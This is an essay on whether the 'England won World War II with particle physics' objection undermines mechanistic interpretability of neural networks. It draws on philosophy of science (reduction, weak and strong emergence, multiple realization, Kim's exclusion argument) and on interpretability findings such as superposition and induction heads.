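# Reductionism and emergence in explaining neural networks: the "England won World War II with particle physics" objection

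## Neural networks, reduction and emergence: the terms of the debate

Some critics of research into the inner workings of neural networks compare it to using particle physics to explain why England won the Second World War. Every soldier, ship and factory consisted of particles, but an account of what those particles did would not tell anyone why England won. The comparison concerns whether a true and complete description of a thing's smallest parts is also a good answer to a question about the whole.

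Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the causal structure of the computation inside it. Whether the comparison is fair to them depends a good deal on what "reduction" and "emergence" mean, and people on both sides use these words loosely.

### What anyone can know about a trained network

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that training fixes; its *activations* are the numbers that it computes afresh for each input. In a common design, one artificial neuron takes the activations x₁ to xₙ of the layer before it, multiplies each by a parameter, adds up the products and a constant b, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

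a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) by doing simple arithmetic on an enormous scale. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 350 billion multiplications and additions. Training sets the parameters by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them in whichever direction makes the predictions slightly better. Developers design this process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by nearly thirty researchers.

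Anyone with a model's weights can read every parameter, record every activation, repeat a run exactly, and change any single number to see what follows. No neuroscientist has anything like that access to a brain. But we still lack an account of which numbers matter when the model adds two figures or refuses a request, and how they produce that behaviour. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) grant that a language model could in principle be written out as a single giant mathematical function, but they hold that this description would, on its own, be useless for explaining what the model does in a given context. They also warn that saying a model "only" multiplies matrices or predicts tokens merely redescribes it and does not settle which causal mechanisms it contains.

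### Features, circuits and superposition

Interpretability researchers therefore look for units larger than the parameter. One such unit is the *feature*, a property of the input or the task that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a photograph showing a wheel. For a given input, the activations of a layer with a thousand neurons are a thousand numbers, which define a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in that space, and the feature's strength for that input is how far the point lies along the direction.

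Single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of thing, in artificial networks and in brains. So do attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one place in a text to another. Early work was roughly based on the hope that each neuron stood for one feature, which these findings contradict. Sharkey and colleagues connect that hope with the "Neuron Doctrine" of neuroscience.

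A leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a layer can hold more features than it has neurons if few of the features occur at once. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated this with very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all five features were always present, the trained network represented the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent nine times out of ten, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart and overlap, so a reading of one feature picks up about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of the strength of the next. The overlap causes little error, because two features seldom occur together and the output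 stage turns most small spillovers into zeros. But because of superposition, researchers can't rely on individual neurons to identify single features. One tool for separating the features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's vocabulary, describe induction heads as an example. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model predicts B. Certain attention heads locate an earlier A, and others attend to the token after it, which is B. This explains only part of the path from input to output. A full account would also explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier B leads it to predict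 B.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the researcher Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that only highlight the pixels an image classifier is most sensitive to. Some people now use the term for any inspection of a model's internals, and others for a particular community of researchers. The narrow sense, which matters here, requires a causal claim, which researchers test by changing one activation, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the output changes.

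Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. This standard is demanding, but it does not specify how large or small the parts of a mechanism must be.

### Three claims called reduction

Philosophers distinguish several things that "reduction" can mean, and the temperature of a gas illustrates three of them.

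*Constitutive reduction*, also called ontological reduction, is the claim that a thing is made of nothing but its lower-level parts and their relations. A hot gas, for example, consists of moving molecules and contains no separate fluid of heat, though many eighteenth-century chemists thought it did. Constitutive reduction is the default view in biology today, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008).

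*Theoretical reduction* relates two bodies of theory. On the model that the philosopher Ernest Nagel set out in 1961, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* covers at length, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's assumptions, with the help of "bridge principles" that link their terms. Take N molecules in a box of volume V. Each molecule that bounces off a wall pushes on it, and Newton's laws, once one adds up the pushes, give the pressure p:

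pV = ⅔ N × (average kinetic energy of a molecule)

Experimenters had found the gas law pV = NkT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Newton's laws contain no term for temperature, so the first formula yields this law only when combined with a bridge principle, which states that the average kinetic energy equals 3/2 kT. The philosopher Paul Needham disputes even this standard example of reduction. He argues that once the reducing theory includes everything the derivation needs, gas temperature does not reduce to average molecular kinetic energy.

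*Explanatory reduction* is the claim that the best explanation of a phenomenon is in terms of its lower-level parts. Whether this is true can depend on what is being explained. A sealed can bursts in a fire because the gas molecules inside move faster and strike the walls harder and more often, and it is hard to think of a better explanation. But the temperature of the room and the thickness of the china explain why a mug of coffee takes half an hour to cool. Listing the paths of its roughly 8 × 10²⁴ water molecules would add nothing useful, because the coffee would have cooled at the same rate with quite different paths and the same temperature.

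These claims do not simply entail one another. In *Has Reductionism Run its Course?*, the physicist Hossenfelder (2019) gives the example of Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which yields the older laws of Coulomb and Faraday without breaking anything into smaller parts. Conversely, biologists explain the nerve impulse by its biochemistry without having derived one whole theory from another, and their explanations still refer to axons. A third combination matters most for the war comparison. *Reductionism in a historical science* describes antireductionists in biology who accept that the physical facts fix all the biological facts but deny that biological explanations must therefore be molecular.

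The debate over neural networks takes the same form. Nobody disputes that a network consists of its parameters and its arithmetic, and nobody yet has a finished theory of either circuits or network behaviour, so the second cannot yet be derived from the first. The remaining questions are about explanation and about research strategy, specifically whether to begin with the smallest parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question of strategy separately, as methodological reduction. The fact that a system has parts does not imply that research should begin with the smallest ones.

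### Supervenience, weak emergence and strong emergence

*Supervenience* means that the whole depends on its parts in such a way that nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower level. Whether the parts also explain the whole is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes a stricter version from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. A family of properties A supervenes on a family B if, necessarily, anything that has a property F in A also has some property G in B, and necessarily anything that has G has F. Let F be "answers *Paris* when asked for the capital of France" and G be a network's complete set of parameters together with its wiring and the rules of its arithmetic. Any exact copy of the network then gives the same answer.

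A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, but different parameters can produce the same behaviour. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing parameters, leaves what the network computes exactly the same. A layer of a thousand neurons can be ordered in 1,000! ways, a number with more than 2,500 digits, without changing the network's behaviour. This is a rather trivial form of what philosophers call multiple realization.

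"Emergence" covers two different ideas. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon *weakly emergent* when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, and *strongly emergent* when truths about it do not follow from truths about the parts even in principle. His example of weak emergence comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. This rule produces "gliders", patterns of five cells that travel diagonally across the grid, one cell every four steps. Neither gliders nor travel appears in the rule, but anyone with patience can deduce them from it.

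In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) gives a sharper definition, under which a large-scale state is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders for a long time, and Bedau knew no way to find out whether it would grow for ever except by running it. Chalmers, in an older note attached to his paper, treats emergence as partly psychological, because it depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. Bedau's definition depends instead on which derivations exist, so even an infinitely fast calculator would still have to simulate.

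Running a neural network is a simulation in Bedau's sense. Whether a given piece of its behaviour also has a shorter derivation is an open question in each case, and much of mechanistic interpretability is a bet that one often exists. The critics could well adopt Bedau's further point that derivations by simulation can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to grasp, and can hide a simpler large-scale explanation of the same facts.

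Strong emergence is another matter. Given the parameters, the input, the order of the operations and the random numbers that the program uses to choose among likely tokens, each output follows by arithmetic. A person with paper and an absurd amount of time could work it out. By Chalmers's definition, then, nothing in a network's input-output behaviour is strongly emergent, and he himself lists "connectionist networks", as people then called them, among the cases where the high-level properties follow from the low-level ones. Most believers in strong emergence also hold that a whole can acquire new powers that act downward on its parts. In a network such a power would show up as an activation that differed from the sum of its inputs, and an engineer could catch it by doing the sum again. (Faulty chips do produce wrong sums, from ordinary physical causes.)

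This argument has two limits. First, whether an output is true, or a lie, depends on the world as well as the network, so we can deduce this only from facts about both. Second, Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. If he is right, a full description of a network's arithmetic might not settle whether the network has experiences, but that is a separate question from which outputs follow from which inputs.

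A critic who cites emergence as an objection to mechanistic interpretability can therefore only mean weak emergence, which is compatible with success at either level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics. Chalmers allows that we may need further levels of explanation to understand weakly emergent phenomena, but the definition does not settle whether we do, or how high those levels must be.

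### "Emergent abilities" in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use "emergent" in their own sense. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On simple arithmetic, for instance, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score jumped at about 13 billion parameters.

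Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly with the model's size. If the test gives credit only when all L digits are right, the score is roughly p to the power L. For a ten-digit answer, the score is 0.1 per cent when p is 0.5, 11 per cent when p is 0.8 and 60 per cent when p is 0.95. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by the number of wrong tokens, the curves became smooth. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit.

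This explains much of the mystery, although someone who needs the whole sum to be right will still see a jump. It has little bearing on weak emergence. The dispute was about the shape of a curve across a family of models, whereas weak emergence concerns how the parts of one system relate to what that system does. A sudden jump and weak emergence can easily occur without each other. The sudden rise of p to the power L follows from a line of algebra, while a skill that improves smoothly with size may rest on interactions that nobody can trace.

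In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell use a definition of emergence from the study of complex systems, which requires more than a jump in performance. They say a system has an emergent property when a few higher-level variables can replace its many-variable mechanism and still describe what it does, as pressure and temperature do for a gas. They also distinguish systems whose complexity grows out of simple parts and simple rules from systems that absorb it from a complex environment. Language models are the second kind because they learn from a vast body of human writing, so rich performance is weaker evidence of emergence in them than in the Game of Life. By this standard, no test score can establish that a language model has emergent properties, and researchers have to find the higher-level variables in its activations.

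## The objection: a war cannot be explained by its particles

The exact wording of the comparison has no known author or published source. The closest passage in print is in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), where the physicist David Deutsch explains why one copper atom is at the tip of the nose of Winston Churchill's statue in Parliament Square, London. He says that Churchill served as prime minister in the House of Commons nearby, that his ideas and leadership contributed to the Allied victory, that people customarily put up statues of such leaders, and that bronze, a traditional material for statues, contains copper.

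Deutsch then imagines a complete theory of particles that starts from the state of the solar system at some earlier date and predicts the atom's path from the mine through the smelter to the sculptor's studio. The prediction would have to refer to atoms all over the planet, including those whose motion we call the Second World War. He thinks that even if it were correct in every detail, it "would explain nothing". Someone who followed it to the end would know that the atom was certain or likely to arrive, but would still have to work out what about all those atoms led to a statue.

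Deutsch is attacking the view that all deep explanation works by analysing things into components. He is even more critical of the opposite view, holism, which holds that the only legitimate explanations are in terms of higher-level systems. He asks whether holists want us to stop looking for the molecular origin of diseases. So his example supports only the conclusion that some facts have a high-level explanation and no lower-level one. He was writing about physics and history, more than twenty years before anyone used the term "mechanistic interpretability".

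### The argument in steps

Critics of mechanistic interpretability rarely write the argument out in full. One way to do so is this:

1. The facts that people most want explained about a neural network are facts about what the whole network does, such as why it refuses some requests and grants others.
2. To explain such a fact, one has to state what it depends on, in terms that a person can follow.
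3. A description of the network's smallest parts and their interactions does not do this.
4. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain networks by describing their smallest parts and interactions.
5. So mechanistic interpretability will not explain the facts that people most want explained.

Premise 4 is about what researchers do, and those who study features and circuits will dispute it. Premise 3 is the main philosophical claim, and there are four different reasons to believe it. The low-level description may be too long for anyone to produce. It may be possible to produce but impossible to understand. It may be understandable but omit the pattern that explains the fact. Or some of the causes may lie outside the thing described, in the economies and alliances behind an army or in the training data and task behind a network.

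These objections call for different remedies. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that his hope of fully reverse-engineering a frontier model rests largely on AI systems a little short of human level doing most of the labour. Such systems would largely answer the complaint about length. They would help less with comprehension, since ten billion parts are no easier to grasp when a machine has labelled them. A longer list of parts will also not supply the explanation if it lies in a large-scale pattern or in the training data.

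### A description too long to produce

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the classic argument about scale in "More Is Different", an essay that *Science* published in 1972. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, and he thought nearly all working scientists did too. But he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, the idea that someone could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He argued that the hypothesis breaks down because of scale and complexity.

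One of Anderson's examples is the ammonia molecule, a shallow pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen atom passes through the base and back tens of billions of times a second, so in its steady state the molecule favours neither side, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly. The sugar molecules that living things make are all twisted in the same direction and never flip. The laws are just as symmetrical for sugar, but a physicist who had worked only with the laws and with very small molecules would be unlikely to guess that large ones behave as if the symmetry were absent. Anderson concluded that each new level of complexity needs its own research, as fundamental as any other.

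The objection that a particle-level explanation would be too long is correct for a war. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and storing one byte about each atom in one soldier would take far more memory than all the world's computers have.

The comparison with the war is weakest here, because the complete low-level account of a neural network's answer is the record of the run. But nobody can produce an account that also explains the role of every part. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that the ambition of fully understanding a model had not worked out, partly because so many small influences affect even a simple answer. When a model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it looks up a stored fact. But the word "Jordan" probably also makes "basketball" slightly more likely on its own, as does the fact that basketball is a common sport, and something else has to keep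 the answer in English. Nanda compares a full account of all this to knowing that a man is speaking 1 per cent faster because he slept half an hour less than usual.

Anderson's point therefore applies to networks in a weaker form. It counts against a complete annotated account of a large model, but not against an account of the three or four influences that matter most to a particular answer, and most explanations of anything are of this second kind.

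### A description nobody could follow

A person reading one operation a second would need about 11,000 years to get through the arithmetic behind a single token from GPT-3. But that is a human limit, and one might think that a reader with enough time and memory would eventually get an explanation from the arithmetic.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam disagreed. In "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975), he describes a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high, and a cubical peg that measures fifteen-sixteenths of an inch. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one, for a geometrical reason. Each side of the peg is shorter than the side of the square hole, but the diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is wider than the round hole. Because the peg and the board are rigid, neither gives way.

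One could also treat the peg as a lattice of atoms (about 10²⁴ for a steel peg) and calculate every path it could take. Some paths would lead through the square hole, but none through the round one. Putnam says that this deduction is either a terrible explanation or not an explanation at all, because it hides the few relevant features among many irrelevant ones. The geometrical explanation is also more general, since it holds for a peg made of wood, plastic, or even a continuous material with no atoms.

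Even a superhuman reader who could easily follow the atomic calculation would learn only about that one steel peg. Similarly, someone who traced a single refusal through every multiplication in a network would learn that this prompt leads to this refusal, but would have to start again to find out whether the same request in French leads to one too. Putnam's complaint is therefore partly that the calculation is too hard for readers to follow, and partly that it doesn't identify what the peg has in common with other pegs.

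### A description without the pattern

Jerry Fodor turned that thought into an argument about whole sciences in "Special Sciences" (1974), by which he meant all the sciences except basic physics. His main example is Gresham's law in economics, usually stated as "bad money drives out good". If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend the poorer coin and hoard the better one. The law covers every monetary exchange, but these exchanges have nothing interesting in common as physical events. In some, people hand over strings of shell beads. In others, they hand over printed paper or sign a cheque.

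This is *multiple realization*: different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level property. Fodor used it against Nagel's model of theoretical reduction. Suppose an economic law runs

S₁ → S₂

where S₁ and S₂ are economic kinds of event. To derive the law from physics, one needs a bridge principle that gives S₁ a physical counterpart, and all that physics can offer is a list:

S₁ ↔ P₁ or P₂ or P₃ or … or Pₙ

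Each item on the list leads, by physical law, to some event that counts as S₂, so no single exchange is mysterious. But no physicist would treat "P₁ or P₂ or …" as a kind to generalise about, since its members belong together only because they are all exchanges of money. The regularity that connects S₁ with S₂ is real and supports predictions about forms of money not yet invented, but it cannot be stated as a regularity in the vocabulary of physics.

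This objection is much harder to dismiss than the complaint that a physical description would be too long or too hard to understand, because it would apply even to someone who could calculate without limit. It depends on what one means by "omits". The physical facts fix all the economic ones, so in one sense a full physical description leaves nothing out. But it contains no term for money, and the reader would have to invent one.

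Multiple realization is easy to find in neural networks. Two networks trained from different random starting values end up with different parameters throughout, but can still give nearly the same answers. A generalization such as "models of this size can translate French" is true of both and has no counterpart at the level of individual parameters.

Fodor's argument applies less clearly to circuits. Nanda told AXRP that he and his colleagues had found induction heads in every transformer (the standard design for language models) they looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters. "Induction head" is already a term like "money", because it identifies a component by what it does, whatever its parameters are. Fodor's argument is therefore a strong objection to explaining behaviour by individual parameters. How strong an objection it is to explaining behaviour by circuits depends on how many circuits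 recur across networks, which is an empirical question.

### Causes outside the system

Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) starts from the observation that a "why" question nearly always means "why this rather than that". In his first example, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocers.

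Garfinkel argues that lower-level explanations often go wrong in the same way. Suppose a fox eats a rabbit. One could explain this by the large number of foxes in the area, or by the exact paths the two animals took that afternoon. The paths explain why this fox ate the rabbit at this place and time. They do not explain well why the rabbit was eaten rather than surviving, because if it had missed this fox, it would probably have met another.

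GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, contains something very like the second fox. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Nanda told AXRP that one attention head strongly raised the score of the correct name, but that when the researchers deleted it, the model did about as well as before because another head in the next layer took over. The first head therefore explains how the model reached its answer, but not why it got the answer right rather than wrong.

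Some contrasts are explained by something outside the system. In another of Garfinkel's examples, a teacher decides in advance that exactly one student in the class will get an A, and Mary gets it for an original and thoughtful paper. Her paper explains why she got the A rather than one of her classmates, but the teacher's rule explains why there was only one A to get. Studying the students one at a time would never uncover that rule.

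The same split applies to induction heads. A particular head, rather than the one beside it, continues repeated text probably because of the random values from which training started. The model has such heads at all because human writing often repeats itself, so copying earlier text improves predictions, which training rewards. This second explanation is about the data and the task. Nanda said in the same interview that mechanistic interpretability is, to a first approximation, entirely about the finished network, so the field has largely chosen to set aside explanations of that kind.

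Yet causes inside and outside a network can be hard to separate, as Nanda's own work on a small transformer illustrates. He trained it on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as with the hours on a clock. The model first memorised the sums it was trained on, and after much more training it suddenly became good at the rest. Nanda reverse-engineered the finished network and found that it did the addition with trigonometry. He could then see that the trigonometric method had grown gradually while the memorised answers were still in place, and that the jump came when the network dropped them. It dropped them because of weight decay, a feature of the training process that favours simpler solutions. Weight decay is not part of the finished network, but Nanda found out how it caused the jump by studying the network's internal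 workings.

A broader version of the complaint about outside causes concerns AI agents, which act in an environment and react to what happens there. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the agent and its environment as one complex system. It argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it in that exact environment. This is close to Bedau's idea of a result that one can derive only by simulation. The essay concedes that coarse-grained models have a realistic chance of predicting behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. The worry is serious for a long-running agent but much less so for a single answer to a single prompt.

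Garfinkel's approach does not always favour the critics. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) includes contrastive explanations among those that interpretability researchers could seek, and some of their standard experiments already have that form. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, one about the Colosseum and one about the Eiffel Tower, for which it outputs "Rome" and "Paris" respectively. The researcher then repeats the Colosseum run, replaces a single activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run, and checks whether the output changes to "Paris". According to Nanda, most replacements do nothing and a few matter enormously. The activations replaced in those few cases help explain why the model outputs "Rome" rather than "Paris", and they are inside the network.

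### Moving the particles of the war

Suppose someone could change the arrangement of particles on Earth on 1 September 1939 and let history run again. Which changes would leave England on the winning side?

Exchanging two electrons would make no difference, because all electrons are identical. But giving every molecule of air over the Atlantic a new position and velocity would eventually change the weather, even if the winds, temperature and pressure stayed the same at first. Small differences in the air grow, which is why weather forecasts lose their value after about two weeks. By June 1944 the weather over the English Channel would have been different on any given day. Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings from 5 to 6 June because of a forecast storm. With different weather, he might have landed in another week, or landed and failed.

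The critics therefore have to concede that the details of the particles affect what happens, and claim only that the Allies still win in nearly all such rearrangements, even though particular battles go differently. Nobody can test that claim by following particles, so historians look at things like production. In 1944 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built roughly 160,000 aircraft between them, while Germany and Japan built fewer than 70,000. Richard Overy, in *Why the Allies Won* (1995), denies that larger economies made victory inevitable, and gives much of the credit to how well the Allies led their forces, used their resources and kept up their will to fight. If Overy is right, the Allies lose in more of the rearrangements than one would expect from the aircraft figures. Historians would still argue about this in terms of economies and leadership even if they had the complete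 particle record.

Some tiny changes would have mattered a great deal. In December 1931 a car struck Churchill on Fifth Avenue in New York and injured him badly. If it had hit him slightly differently, he might have died, and Britain's prime minister in 1940 might have been Lord Halifax, who was willing to explore peace terms that May. Churchill dies before 1940 in countless arrangements of particles, whether under a car or of pneumonia. As with Fodor's monetary exchanges, nothing physical sets these arrangements apart from the rest except that Churchill is dead in all of them, so we can't explain why these changes matter and the others don't without mentioning him.

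One can put the point a little more exactly. Let D be a high-level description, such as "the Allies can outproduce the Axis and will stay allied". D helps to explain the victory if

P(victory | D) is much higher than P(victory | not D)

where the probabilities range over the many particle arrangements that fit each description. A complete particle description picks out a single arrangement. It settles whether D is true, but it gives no comparison with arrangements in which D is false, and nothing in it distinguishes D from the endless other descriptions that also happen to fit.

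The war case is therefore an argument against explanatory reduction for this question and at this level, but not against constitutive reduction. Physics can still be part of the explanation. In 1940 two physicists in Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot, built a cavity magnetron, which produced powerful radio waves only about ten centimetres long. It made possible a radar set small enough for an aircraft and precise enough to find a surfaced submarine at night, and it helped the Allies win the Battle of the Atlantic. An explanation of why the aircraft found the submarines has to include wavelengths. The example therefore gives no general reason to prefer the highest available level of explanation, and a critic applying it to neural networks still has to show that circuits are more like the particles than like the magnetron.

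### Hendrycks and Hiscott on complex systems

In May 2025, the website AI Frontiers published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott. They do not mention the war, but their argument is closer to this objection than that of any other published critique of mechanistic interpretability.

Hendrycks and Hiscott begin with complex systems, which they say have "countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components". As such systems grow, scientists stop analysing them at the smallest scale and turn to emergent patterns, collective behaviour and statistics. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain what a person does by measuring the contribution of every neuron. It would be intractable to understand living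 things by working up from subatomic particles. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that today's AI models are complex systems too, because the pioneers of deep learning discovered that more complex systems are more powerful. The greater complexity also makes them more opaque.

A driver often cannot say why she chose one parking space over the one next to it, because the choice came from too many small influences that she never noticed. If people cannot spell out their own reasoning, it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of the reasoning of a model of similar complexity. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that it is only an assumption that AI models reason through specific processes a human could grasp. They also doubt that anyone could compress a terabyte of parameters into a paragraph, and they list several interpretability methods that they think have been disappointing.

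Hendrycks and Hiscott take their positive advice from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, "Operate at the level of most invariances". An invariance is something that stays the same while other things change. For example, the pressure of a gas in a sealed box at a fixed temperature stays the same while its molecules rearrange. They argue that networks have such a level because models often keep largely the same overall behaviour after someone removes entire layers. They infer that individual components reveal much less than the organisation between them. They therefore recommend that researchers begin with high-level characteristics, and they favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. They would give mechanistic work fewer resources rather than end it, and would plan for AI safety on the assumption that such work will fail.

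The comparisons support some parts of the objection better than others. Weather forecasters ignore molecules, but they still work from the bottom up. Their computer models divide the atmosphere into cells a few kilometres across and use the laws of motion and heat to calculate how air, heat and moisture pass between them. These calculations produce large-scale patterns such as storms. A researcher who studies circuits could fairly describe her own work as the same kind of bottom-up method with well-chosen parts. Psychologists avoid neurons partly because they cannot observe most of them, but researchers do not face that obstacle with a network. The evidence about missing layers shows that much of a network's behaviour does not depend on any one component. It is a weaker reason to think that the components are uninformative, since the backup head in GPT-2 Small was also a discovery about components.

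*Interpretability through two lenses* (2025) presents a milder version of the same view. The essay describes mainstream interpretability as reductionist, like a biologist's mapping of the pathways in a cell. It recommends complementing that work with a search for "emergent simplicities", simple underlying principles of the kind that physicists look for. Physics is therefore an example of finding simple laws that cover many cases here, rather than of pointless detail as in the war comparison.

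Hendrycks and Hiscott make three of the four claims. They say that a full step-by-step account of a model's reasoning is probably intractable to produce, that an account short enough for a person to hold in mind would lose too much, and that the properties worth knowing about emerge at a higher level. They put this last claim more cautiously than Fodor would, saying that higher-level analysis is "often enough" and that lower-level inspection "can be unnecessary or even misleading". They do not make the remaining claim, that the causes of a model's behaviour lie outside it. They mention the driver's surroundings only as an example of influences that people cannot report, and their preferred alternative, representation engineering, also involves looking for answers inside the network.

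## The reductionist replies

Objections like the war comparison were raised earlier in physics and the philosophy of mind, and reductionists in those fields have had decades to answer them. Some of their answers also apply to neural networks, but others support a claim that nobody in this debate denies.

### Weinberg and the cold front

The physicist Steven Weinberg defended reductionism in The New York Review of Books in 1995. He thought its critics had confused two doctrines. "Petty" reductionism holds that things behave as they do because of their constituents. For example, a diamond is hard because its carbon atoms fit together neatly. "Grand" reductionism holds that all of nature is the way it is because of simple universal laws, apart from initial conditions and historical accidents.

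Weinberg also distinguished reductionism as a view of nature from reductionism as a research programme. He accepted that someone predicting tomorrow's weather may do better to think about cold fronts than about the physics of air. But cold fronts behave as they do because of the properties of air and water vapour, which depend on chemistry and physics. He imagined every scientific principle as a dot on a huge chart, with arrows running into it from the principles that explain it. The arrows all seem to trace back to a common source.

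The philosopher Mary Midgley asked how the language of physics could convey that George was allowed home from prison at last on Sunday. Weinberg replied that he knew of no physicist who wanted to use physics for that. He granted that people and prisons are too complicated to predict by tracking their particles, and that George's happiness interests us in a different way from his electrons. He claimed only that reductionism rules out certain other explanations, such as a soul or a life force with laws of its own.

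For neural networks, this means that nobody can appeal to a free-standing principle of machine honesty. If a model answers truthfully a thousand times and then lies, something about its parameters and inputs accounts for the difference. But critics of mechanistic interpretability accept this. They complain that a low-level account is too long, is too hard to follow, misses the pattern that matters or omits outside causes, and Weinberg's argument is compatible with all four complaints.

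Weinberg's defense of reductionism also fits interpretability research poorly. A network's closest equivalent to fundamental laws is its arithmetic, which is known and is the same for every model of a given design. Models of the same design differ in their parameters, which on Weinberg's scheme would count as accidents, like the size and orbit of the Earth. Finding out what the parameters do is petty reductionism, which he thought was "not worth a fierce defense" because studying a thing's constituents only sometimes explains it.

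### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim's argument goes further by challenging the idea that higher-level properties cause anything at all. Kim directed it at philosophers who hold that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block, 2003) sets out the argument before arguing against it.

When one event causes another, only some of the cause's properties matter. If a singer's voice breaks a glass, the pitch and loudness of the sound help to break it, but the meaning of the words does not. Kim asks whether mental properties are more like the pitch or the meaning. Let M be a toothache and M\* the wish to see a dentist, and let P and P\* be the brain states on which M and M\* supervene.

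1. Suppose that M causes M\*.
2. Anyone in brain state P\* has the wish M\*, so M can produce M\* only by producing P\*.
3. P is already a sufficient cause of P\*.
4. M is not the same property as P.
5. If an effect has one sufficient cause, no second one is at work, except in unusual cases such as two assassins whose bullets strike at the same moment.
6. So M does not cause P\*, and therefore does not cause M\* either.

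This conclusion is hard to believe, and Kim thinks we should avoid it by giving up step 4. On his view, the toothache does cause the wish, because the toothache is a physical state. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) calls the position he attacks unstable and says it threatens to collapse into either reductionism or dualism. The argument would work the same way if M were a language model's "recognising that a request is harmful" and P the activations on which this depends.

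Block rejects step 5. Mental properties supervene on physiological ones, physiological properties on molecular ones, and so on down, so if a lower-level cause always excludes a higher-level one, all causal power drains to the bottom level of physics. Physicists do not know whether there is a bottom level. If there isn't, then on this reasoning nothing causes anything, and a tobacco company's lawyer could argue that whether cancer ever kills anyone is an open question in particle physics. Block concludes that causes at different levels do not compete and are not separate amounts of work that could be added together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* records that other philosophers avoid the exclusion argument's conclusion by adopting a different account of causation.

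Kim replies that being a sleeping pill and the chemical property that makes a particular pill work are both properties of the whole pill. If the chemical property is what causes sleep, the causal power has not drained from the pill into its atoms. Block answers that this addresses a version of the argument about properties defined by their effects, but not the version based on supervenience.

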